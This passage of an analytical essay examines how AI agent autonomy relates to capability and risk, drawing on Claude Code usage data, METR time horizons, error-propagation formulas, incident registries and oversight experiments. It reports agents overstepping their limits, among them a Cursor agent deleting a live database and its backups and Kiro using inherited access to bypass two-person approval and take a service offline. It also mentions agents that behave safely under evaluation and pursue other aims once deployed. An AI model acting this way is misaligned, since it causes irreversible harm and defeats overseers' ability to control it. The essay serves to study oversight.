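| Public-interface tool calls with some human involvement | 87% | 67% |

In the first two rows, experienced users both trusted the agent more and stopped it more often. Anthropic attributes this apparent contradiction to a change in how they supervise. A beginner who approves each action has little need to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but an interruption in 9% of turns doesn't show whether anyone was watching the other 91%. Experienced users may also attempt harder work that needs more correction.

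Automatic approval became more common as users gained experience, but the data can't fully separate the effect of trust from the effect of capability. The people who reached 750 sessions may have been keen on automation from the beginning. They had also joined after mid-September 2025, so they needed about five sessions a day to get there by mid-February, and their later sessions would often have used newer models. Part of the increase could be a response to better models.

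Claude detected human involvement in a smaller share of tool calls on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler, than on trivial ones, such as editing a line of code. (Both true figures are probably lower, because Claude sometimes detected a human who wasn't taking part.) This is a problem for the claim that capability caps autonomy, because people who matched autonomy to ability should stay closest to the hardest work, where a model is most likely to fail. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them, and that complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users.

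Anthropic found that in 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. How independently a model works therefore depends partly on how well it recognises its own uncertainty, and a more capable model might work less independently because it is better at this. Anthropic didn't establish whether Claude asked at the right moments.

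The researchers also had Claude score 998,481 tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, then average the scores for groups of similar actions. Autonomy meant how far the agent acted independently instead of following explicit instructions. Routine checks on whether a computer system was still running scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Few groups scored high on both. Many of the riskiest were probably security tests, such as planting hidden code to steal access keys (8.0 for autonomy, 6.0 for risk).

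Ordinary scheduled programs checked servers and sent reminders long before language models existed, so a system needs very little capability to be given high autonomy on an easy task. The scores also suggest that people allow more independence where mistakes do little harm. But Claude assigned both scores by its own judgement, without fixed criteria, and may have rated an action as riskier because no human seemed to be involved. Each tool call is also a separate entry in the sample, so long jobs are counted many times, and software engineering makes up nearly half of the sample.

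### Deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes from its data that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, and it calls this gap between autonomous capacity and exercised autonomy a *deployment overhang*. If the gap is large, something other than capability is limiting autonomy, and people could give agents much more independence without waiting for better models.

One piece of evidence is how long Claude Code works in a turn before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median stayed near 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the 99.9th percentile (the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic argues that there would have been jumps if capability alone drove the trend, and that users' growing trust, more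 ambitious projects and product improvements probably contributed.

The smooth rise counts against the simplest version of the push claim, in which a better model immediately gets more autonomy, but it doesn't rule out a delayed effect. People take weeks to switch to a new model and discover what it can do, which would turn a sudden gain in capability into a gradual gain in autonomy. The trend also depends partly on the users. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled in about a month and people returned from holiday projects to more limited tasks at work.

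Anthropic also found that Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This fits the push claim well, since Anthropic released new models during those months and people intervened less as results improved. It is weaker evidence of an overhang, because the earlier models may have needed the extra supervision.

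Some tasks, such as renaming a variable, take little time, so the 45-second median also does not show that users give the model less autonomy than it can handle.

### What time horizons measure

Anthropic also contrasts its turn lengths with the *time horizons* published by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures measure different things, so the sevenfold gap between them is not a direct measure of how far capability exceeds the autonomy systems are given.

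METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long each task in its collection takes a human expert, usually by paying experts to do it. Each model then attempts the tasks several times with no human help. METR fits a curve to the results, which in its usual form gives the probability that the model completes a task of human length $t$ as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

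where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer and $h$ is the 50% time horizon. A task of length $h$ gives $P = 1/2$. The horizon is a measure of difficulty, with human working time as its unit, and METR states outright that it isn't the length of time an agent can act autonomously.

Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. An agent that worked seven times as fast as an expert would complete a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, about the length of the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code. The longest turns could then already be near the limit of what the model can do, with no overhang. The actual ratio varies between tasks, so the comparison can't show that there is an overhang, or how large it is.

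A 50% chance of success is also too low for most unattended work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check, and a failed attempt harms nobody. A model may be unable to do a task even when it is well within the model's horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third and always failed at another third. A manager would have to know which of these groups a job resembled before deciding whether to leave it to GPT-5.

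Horizons have grown much longer since the February comparison. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, as of October 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12.0 hours, corrected from about 14.5, and that horizons had been doubling roughly every 129 days since 2023. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Part of the reason is that only 31 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and for 26 of those METR had estimated the human time instead of measuring it (METR, 2026).

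On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models kept improving exponentially at some tasks but were weaker at those that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. This weakness in judgement matters for the overhang because working alone for days involves many choices that no automatic check can score. The overhang may be large in debugging but absent in choosing what to research.

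Other researchers have questioned how precise time horizons are. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

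These results also count against supporting the push claim by comparing the growth rates of autonomy and capability. The longest Claude Code turns nearly doubled in three months and time horizons double in about four, but turn length measures how long a program runs, while a time horizon measures difficulty on a scale with uneven steps. A faster model could raise the horizon and shorten the turns.

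Researchers could measure an overhang directly by rerunning a sample of real jobs that people supervised, this time without supervision, and counting how many turned out just as well. Anthropic's data are consistent with a sizeable overhang in programming, where tests catch many mistakes. But the data cover only one company's models and provide little evidence about law or medicine, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

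### Users, defaults and attention

Later data allow a comparison of people using similar models. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). This division resembles Parasuraman and colleagues' separate ratings for the stages of a task.

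Users who knew more about the subject, and so could better judge Claude's work, had it do more per instruction. A typical prompt set off about 5 actions by Claude in a novice's session and 12 in an expert's, or 140% more. Much of this gap reflects differences in the work and in the people doing it. After adjusting for the kind of task, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, Anthropic found 9% more actions for each step up a five-point scale of expertise, or about 41% more from the bottom to the top. The model's capability doesn't readily explain this remaining difference in the autonomy Claude exercised.

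Counting the decisions people make can overstate how much control they keep. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code, which the researchers had randomly assigned to favour one option or another. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time. Some would have chosen it anyway, but a count of decisions would attribute every choice to the analysts, including those that the agent's preference determined.

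Product settings have a large effect too. During the February study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Later in 2026, Anthropic changed the default for its Pro, Max and Team plans to auto mode, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. In this mode, a program checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A user who had never changed the settings would then have a more autonomous agent, even with the same model.

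The reasons for the switch bear on the cap claim. According to *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, Anthropic found that users approved 97% of requests for permission, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but when Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command, only 13.6% refused it. Users' approval did not reliably limit the agent to what it could safely do. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude put to them, so they paid attention to what the agent was going to do, but much less to the individual steps.

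Attention is also scarce at Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Part of that ratio presumably comes from people running several agents at once, so it doesn't mean that each agent worked alone for longer. But even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, and many now build tools to monitor agents instead. More capable models add to the load because they produce more useful work. How much of it a person checks then depends on the hours available, whether or not the model is good enough to go unchecked.

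## Why the same model can be more dangerous with more autonomy

The less of an agent's work people check, the more of its mistakes take effect. This is the heart of the case for rating autonomy separately, because it means an operator can make a model more dangerous without changing what the model is able to do. The argument has four premises:

1. Every system sometimes acts wrongly, and a more capable one usually does so less often.
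2. The more actions a system takes, the more wrong actions it takes.
3. People catch some wrong actions before they do any harm.
4. The wrong actions that people miss do harm, which can be slight or severe.

An agent with more autonomy usually takes more actions, because it doesn't wait for anyone. People also catch fewer of its errors, because they look at less of its work. The risk can therefore rise even if capability stays the same. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, more autonomy requires weaker oversight, because a system can gain autonomy only if outside direction becomes less frequent or less strong.

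### Counting the errors that get through

Let $N$ be the number of actions a system takes, $p$ the share that are wrong, and $c$ the share of those wrong actions that people catch in time. The expected number of errors that get through is

$$N \times p \times (1 - c)$$

Multiplying this by the average harm per error gives the expected harm. The table applies the formula, with invented numbers, to a coding agent that changes a company's software.

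| Situation | Actions | Error rate | Share caught | Errors made | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, careful review | 1,000 | 0.5% | 90% | 5 | 0.5 |
| Older model, no review | 1,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 5 | 5 |
| Better model, relaxed review | 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Better model, no review, more work | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0% | 10 | 10 |

If the company stops reviewing the older model's work, ten times as many errors get through, although the model is the same. The better model makes a fifth as many errors, but its reviewers have relaxed and catch only half of them, so the company is no safer than it was with the older model and careful review. If the company trusts the better model enough to give it ten times as much work with no review, 10 errors get through. Keeping that number at 0.5 would require an error rate of 0.005%, a hundredth of the older model's.

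The total number of errors isn't always the right figure to compare. If the company's staff would otherwise have made the same 10,000 changes by hand, at a 0.2% error rate, the unattended agent would halve the number of errors. In the table, most of the better model's extra risk comes from the extra work, while ending the review only doubles the risk.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, give a formal version of the argument for a single decision:

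$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Loss}] = P(F) \times P(H \mid F, A) \times \mathbb{E}[S \mid H]$$

Here $P(F)$ is the probability that the system fails, $P(H \mid F, A)$ is the probability that a failure turns into harm at automation level $A$, and $\mathbb{E}[S \mid H]$ is the expected severity of that harm. The middle term plays the same role as $1 - c$. If every faulty output does harm once carried out, the middle term is the probability that a faulty output is carried out. An organisation can measure that probability and lower it, for example by adding a confirmation step or a faster off switch.

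The formula assumes that the failure rate doesn't depend on the level of automation. Srivastava and Sah note that this assumption can be wrong in either direction. Highly automated systems may have a lower failure rate because organisations test them more thoroughly, or a higher one because they handle more decisions and so meet more unusual cases. Lassiter and Bent write that harmful behaviour becomes more likely as agents gain autonomy. However, the risk score they describe multiplies the probability of a violation by its expected severity, which leaves out the number of actions and the share of errors people catch. A supervised agent and an unsupervised copy of it would get the same score if they behaved identically.

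Srivastava and Sah illustrate their formula with the trading firm Knight Capital. In 2012 the firm installed new software with a configuration error that reactivated old code, and it lost $440 million in 45 minutes before staff stopped the program. Srivastava and Sah estimate that stronger oversight would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million and that better testing would have cut it to about $45 million, but both estimates rest on assumed probabilities. They also infer a 98% chance of failure from this one loss, and a single event can't show how likely it was. The case still illustrates the premises well, because the software needed very little ability to do this much damage. It needed only the authority to place orders and nobody in a position to stop it quickly.

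### Errors that cluster, spread or hide

The formula gives an average, and individual runs will stay fairly close to it if errors are independent, meaning that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. Suppose the older model makes its 1,000 changes every night without review. It would average 5 errors a night and make 20 or more on fewer than one night in a million.

Now suppose that all the errors have a single cause, such as a misread instruction, so that the agent gets all 1,000 changes wrong on one night in 200 and none wrong on the others. The average is still 5 errors a night, but the company faces an occasional disaster instead of a few small faults every night. Knight Capital's loss happened this way, when one configuration error affected trading for 45 minutes.

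When errors cluster, supervision can be much more or much less valuable than the formula suggests. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors and stops the agent at the first one caught would let through an average of about 0.1 errors on the disastrous night, instead of 1,000. But if the reviewer misreads the instruction in the same way as the agent, all 1,000 errors get through.

Errors can also spread, because an agent builds later steps on earlier ones. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* warns that simple errors can compound when no user intervenes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works out what this implies for how much a company should review. Let $k$ be the cost of reviewing one action, $h$ the expected harm from one unreviewed action before any spreading, and $\beta$ the strength with which errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The cheapest share of actions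 to leave unreviewed is then

$$a^* = \frac{k - h}{2\beta h}$$

provided the result lies between 0 and 1. If errors don't spread, the best policy is all or nothing: review everything when an action's expected harm exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and otherwise review nothing. Spreading changes this considerably. With $\beta = 1.5$ and expected harm at 80% of the review cost, the company should leave only about 8% of actions unreviewed, even though each review costs more than the harm it would prevent in isolation. When the expected harm is a little under a third of the review cost, the share rises to 78%. The model is conceptual and nobody has estimated $\beta$ from real agents, but it gives a reason for partial autonomy that the simpler formula doesn't.

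Deliberate errors are the hardest to fit into the formula. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) includes, among the risks of losing control, agents that behave safely during evaluation and pursue other aims once deployed. The error rate of such an agent depends on whether it predicts that it is being watched. If a developer measured a rate close to zero under supervision and then ended the supervision, that rate would no longer apply. The share of errors caught would also be misleading, because reviewers who notice 90% of honest mistakes may notice few of the harmful actions that an agent chose because they look normal.

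### Autonomy in incident records

Real incidents fit the argument but are weak evidence for it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of incidents and security flaws involving AI agents. In 336 of them, a generative AI system itself took the action. The share of these that involved actual harm, rather than a demonstration of what could go wrong, was 8% for assistants, 8% for agents that need approval, 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones.

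Kumar and colleagues warn against attributing this pattern to autonomy. Records of attacks in the wild and of failures without an attacker nearly always involve actual harm, while researchers' demonstrations and reports of security flaws hardly ever do. Only two of the records of such attacks and failures involve agents that need approval, while 33 involve fully autonomous agents. The pattern may therefore reflect how people found out about the problems. The registry also doesn't count agents that ran without incident, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from it for any autonomy level.

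*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines how incidents differ rather than how often they occur. It sorts 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure and compares cases in which a person took part at every step with cases in which the agent took the lead. All 12 kinds occurred in both groups, but the groups differed in how far the harm reached, whether anyone could undo it and how long people had to step in.

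In 60 of the incidents, people could see that something was wrong but had no real chance to stop it, and the system had high autonomy in 54 of these. In one, a coding agent in the code editor Cursor deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. One of the six low-autonomy cases was a false news alert from Apple Intelligence, which announced a winner of a darts championship before the final took place.

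The figure of 54 out of 60 is less informative than it looks because Wang and colleagues classed an incident as high-autonomy when the agent proceeded without a person present at each step, and an absent person will necessarily have less time to intervene. They conclude that the same model can fail differently on the same task under different settings. This is plausible, but their incidents involve many models doing different jobs.

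The incidents are better evidence that the harm per error varies. If an agent proposes the wrong deletion and waits for approval, someone spends a minute rejecting it, but if the agent goes ahead without asking, it may destroy the only copy of the data. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) accounts for this by distinguishing an action's severity from its "blast radius", or how widely the harm is felt. It argues that when harm is irreversible, neither review nor the ability to undo actions can replace prevention, which requires removing the agent's ability to do the harm. A reviewer who stops 99 out of 100 wrong deletions still lets one through, while an agent without permission to delete can't make any. Removing that permission limits the agent's tools without changing its autonomy level.

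### Harm that needs little autonomy

The formula counts mistakes that somebody wants to prevent, but in misuse the person directing the system wants the harm. A fraudster who reads a model's drafts, discards the unconvincing ones and sends the best is closely involved at every step, which makes things worse for the victim. Restricting the model to answering questions would do little to stop the fraud.

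Misuse makes up a large part of the recorded harm from AI. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) classified 9,001 incidents from three public databases, putting 43% under malicious actors and misuse and 13% under failures and limitations of the AI systems. These are shares of press-reported incidents, not rates of harm, but they suggest that the argument from uncaught errors covers a minority of recorded incidents. Morris and colleagues similarly expect the risks from systems below Expert AGI (the 90th percentile of skilled adults) to come more from what people do with them, by accident or on purpose.

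Autonomy can increase the scale of misuse. A fraudster can hold only so many conversations in a day, but an agent that finds victims and answers them by itself removes that limit.

Persuasion also needs very little autonomy. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 6,923 people exchanged text messages with an AI system or a human persuader. The AI shifted people's views on British policy questions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters chose the topics and prepared in advance. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI increased donations, relative to a conversation on an unrelated subject, by more than three times as much as talking to a professional canvasser did.

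In these experiments the AI only had to reply to messages, using a strategy the researchers had given it. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. A short-lived effect could still matter in the last week of an election campaign.

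When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of about the same length and at about the same speed as the debaters, its advantage disappeared, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. This limit didn't change who directed the conversation or require anyone to approve a message, so it wouldn't affect the AI's autonomy level. An operator could reduce this risk by limiting message length and speed, which neither of DeepMind's scales measures.

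A system can also take a huge number of actions without much autonomy. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and every reply could mislead someone. The $N$ in the formula depends on how many people use a system as well as how long it works unattended, so a popular chatbot could do more total harm than a highly autonomous agent with few users.

### Approvals that add little protection

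Even where autonomy matters, a lower level may not make a system much safer. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* cites safety frameworks that treat a model as more dangerous once it can complete certain tasks by itself, such as earning its own revenue. A level 4 agent that could earn money after one simple approval would not meet that threshold, although it is about as risky as a level 5 agent that meets it by earning money unaided.

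A routine approval leaves the formula's share of errors caught close to zero, because the user has no particular reason to refuse. An approval protects people when it comes just before the step that could do damage and the user understands what the agent is about to do. The level alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the difference between levels 4 and 5 is large or negligible.

An agent may also bypass the approval step. Wang and colleagues describe how Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, inherited the elevated access of an engineer who had asked it to fix a bug, and used it to bypass the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. The agent decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in, which took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. A rating based on the company's written rules would have understated the agent's autonomy.

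Human involvement can even add errors, for example when the material is too complex for the user to follow. The formula can allow for this with one more term. If reviewers spoil a share $e$ of the actions that were right, the expected number of errors becomes

$$N \times [\,p(1 - c) + (1 - p)\,e\,]$$

With the invented numbers for the older model, careful review removes 4.5 errors per 1,000 actions. It does more harm than good if reviewers introduce errors into more than about 1 in 220 of the correct actions. For the better model, relaxed review removes only 0.5 errors per 1,000, so the limit is about 1 in 2,000. A reviewer who improves a weak model's work can therefore make a strong model's work worse. This comparison treats all errors as equally bad, but a company might accept a few extra small mistakes for a better chance of preventing a disaster.

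### Sorting the risks

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) separates risks that grow as agents become more autonomous, such as loss of control and breaches of privacy, safety and security, from risks that an agent inherits from its underlying model, such as unfairness and misplaced trust. It places inaccuracy, inconsistency and false information in both groups, presumably because the model produces the error and autonomy lets it have wider effects.

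The table sorts some of the risks discussed above by which change would increase each one most. These classifications are judgements rather than measurements, and most of them depend partly on the tools an agent has.

| Risk | Depends mainly on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expert help for someone planning harm | Capability | The person supplies the intention and can carry out the plan |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Capability, and the number of people reached | Replying to messages is enough |
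| A simple mistake repeated at high speed | Autonomy | It takes little skill, and the damage depends on how soon someone stops it |
| Ordinary mistakes in long tasks | Both, in opposite directions | Skill makes errors rarer, while autonomy lets more of them take effect |
| Deliberate evasion of oversight | Both, in the same direction | The system needs the skill to hide what it is doing and the opportunity to do it |
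| Supervisors who stop paying attention | Both, in the same direction | The system has to work well enough to earn trust and be free to continue when attention lapses |
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Neither very much | Repeated conversation is enough |

The last row shows that some harms would not register on either scale. Of the 54 incidents of unhealthy dependence that Wang and colleagues found, 49 were at low autonomy, and many involved companion chatbots that only talked. How the company designed the product and how long someone used it probably mattered more than the chatbot's capability or autonomy.

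The biggest difficulty for the formula is that supervisors lose attention as a system improves, which links the error rate to the share of errors caught, two quantities the formula treats as separate. Wang and colleagues describe a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months and had posted videos praising it. On his last journey, he had his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds in the 37 minutes Autopilot was on, despite repeated warnings. The car then drove under a lorry crossing the road. Autopilot's good record had made him less ready to catch a failure. If this happens generally, people catch a smaller share of errors as the error rate falls, even when the system's official autonomy level hasn't changed.

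## Experiments that change autonomy while the system stays the same

Researchers can't tell from one crash whether months of trouble-free automation made a driver stop watching the road, because the driver might have been inattentive anyway. They can test this by giving people the same machine and varying how much it does alone. If people catch fewer of its failures when it does more, autonomy itself has lowered the share of errors caught, which is the term of the risk formula that autonomy is supposed to change.

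### Taking over from a machine that has failed

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, ran experiments of this kind long before language models existed. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, and varied how much control people kept over the decisions. When the system failed, people who had lost track of the situation took longer to make decisions on their own. Their level of control was a major factor in how much they lost track.

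Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People have to understand the map to choose a route themselves, but they can watch a program choose one without that understanding. The experiment measured awareness and speed, not harm. It comes close to holding capability constant because it mainly changed the person's control, not the quality of the program's advice.

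Their results favoured intermediate levels of automation, but later findings were mixed. The best summary is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues. It covers 18 experiments, picked from a much larger literature using criteria that Jamieson and Skraaning accept as reasonable. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree is higher when the machine does more of one stage of a task, or when it takes on later stages, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. For each experiment, Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Tau is 1 if the result always rises with automation, −1 if it always falls and 0 if there is no consistent relationship.

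| Result | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance, while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people report it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore helped while the automation worked and hurt when it failed. The evidence is weakest for workload, which fell with more automation in six experiments, rose in two and showed no relationship in four. The averages show only how consistent each effect was. A tau of −0.34 could mean that people lost two seconds or twenty, because the researchers ranked results by whether the differences were statistically significant, not by their size.

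The losses were most consistent in experiments where the machine went from supplying information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, tau rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Only two of the six appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the second figure is weakly supported. Each step up in automation seems to bring some risk, so the meta-analysis doesn't support a general rule that medium automation is best. It recommends only that people keep some part in choosing actions and carrying them out where it matters that they can take over. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance*, a 2014 experiment on piloting, is consistent with this advice. When the computer found and identified targets but the pilot controlled weapons release, pilots responded faster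 in a monitoring task than they did under full automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such findings from simple experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces. The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students.

The results are also difficult to apply to AI agents. Performance after a breakdown measures how well people take over once the automation has obviously stopped. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends a similar test for agents that work with little supervision, including how long a person takes to acknowledge a handover and regain competent control. But a language-model agent often fails by finishing the wrong job and reporting success. The person then has to notice the failure before taking over, and the older experiments on breakdowns provide little evidence of how often people would notice.

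### Involvement and task success

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) varied how involved people were with a single language-model agent. The agent, built on GPT-3.5, wrote a plan for an everyday task and then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers divided 248 people into four groups. In one group, the agent did everything alone. People in another could edit the plan, those in a third could approve or change each action, and those in the fourth could do both. Everyone began each task with the same plan, so the experiment holds the model constant unusually well. Three of the six plans were flawed. The researchers measured task success and trust.

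On average, human involvement made little difference. The agent reached the correct result 54% of the time alone and 56% when people took part in both stages. But involvement helped on some tasks and hurt on others, as three examples show.

| Task | Agent alone | People edit the plan | People oversee the actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
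| Changing a weekly alarm (correct plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Planning a trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step. People could fix this by splitting the step, but few did. The alarm plan needed no changes, so editing could only make it worse. In the travel task, the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. People could catch this error only while overseeing the agent's actions, and most of them missed it.

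People who took part were less confident in the result, but no better at telling a correct result from a wrong one. Among those who could not edit the flawed plan for booking a television repair, at least 90% trusted it. The experiment also doesn't weight mistakes by their consequences, so a mistaken currency trade counts the same as a mistaken alarm.

Collaboration looks better in *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), which compares agents that work alone with agents that can also message a person and wait for a reply. In 150 sessions, 99 people worked with a GPT-4o agent on travel plans, data analysis or the related-work section of a research paper. Users preferred the joint result to the autonomous agent's in 86% of cases for travel, 74% for data analysis and 66% for related work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites similar results for other systems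 that people can steer.

These comparisons measure quality and satisfaction, not harm, and they varied more than autonomy. The collaborative agent had an extra planning step, and people gave it preferences and knowledge that the autonomous agent, which saw only the initial request, never received. The results show that a person can improve the work, but not that an autonomous agent would do worse than a supervised one if both had the same information.

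In a separate test, a language model played the user and the agent had at most 30 steps. GPT-4o delivered 87% of its travel plans when it worked alone and 74% when it collaborated. The delivered plans scored higher with collaboration (0.67 against 0.59 out of 1), but if undelivered plans count as zero, the averages are 0.49 with collaboration and 0.52 without. The same calculation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet favours collaboration, by 0.64 to 0.57.

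### Experiments that count harmful actions

Very few experiments vary an agent's autonomy and count the harmful actions that follow. In the closest to a direct test, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent was a script that proposed the same 18 actions to everyone, so its capability couldn't vary. The day's tasks required 11 of them. The other seven went beyond what anyone had asked for. They included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet and reading private messages.

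One group approved or refused every action. For another group, a language model had already screened the actions. It let eight through and referred ten to the person, including all seven that overreached. A third group set rules in advance, choosing whether the agent could always act, must ask first or must never act for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

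| | Approve every action | Model screens actions | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for approval per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching requests that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreaching actions carried out, out of 7 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

Yan had no group in which the agent acted without any approval, but the script would have carried out all seven overreaching actions in that case. Requiring approval for every action therefore stopped about 60% of them. This is a rare estimate of the share of errors people catch when the system stays the same, and it is well below the 90% that a company might hope for from careful review.

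Little of the extra overreach came from the freedom the rules gave the agent. People chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching requests that came back to them. They had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions carried out in this group, and the other 15 ran automatically. Selection may explain part of the high approval rate, since anyone who had chosen "never" for a category no longer saw requests about it, but it can't explain why more overreaching actions went ahead overall. Yan added people to this group after the random assignment had ended, and the difference from the screening group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

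The screening model removed eight requests, all about harmless actions, yet people weren't stricter with the ten that remained. If tiredness were the main reason for careless approvals, having fewer requests to review should have made them stricter. However, the whole session took only about 11 minutes, so people had little time to get tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) proposes a curve for how review changes as requests pile up, but the curve comes from a simulation, and the paper leaves fitting it to real reviewers as the next step.

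People who approved every action also refused about 6% of the required ones. With these figures, the extended risk formula gives the point at which approval starts to block more useful actions than overreaching ones. If $p$ is the share of actions that overreach, the two are equal when

$$0.60\,p = 0.06\,(1 - p)$$

which gives a $p$ of about 9%. Overreach made up 39% of the simulated day, so approval was clearly worthwhile. If a real agent overreached in 2% of its actions and people refused at the same rates, they would block about five useful actions for every overreaching one, which could still be worthwhile if the overreach did serious harm.

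Overreach also only approximates harm. Nearly everyone approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, and many travellers would probably welcome one. No participant risked their own money or messages. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, including those whose rules allowed the most overreach.

*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) compares people working by hand, an AI system with checks and confirmation steps, and the AI system working unsupervised without them, with 25 trials each. The unsupervised system took two unsafe actions, and there were none in the other two conditions. If two unsafe actions fell at random among the 50 AI trials, both would land in the unsupervised condition about a quarter of the time, so the result is weak evidence of a difference in safety. The difference in task success was larger, with 23 tasks completed with the checks and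 17 without. But the checks also gave the model more informative error messages, so the experiment changed the help it received as well as its freedom to act.

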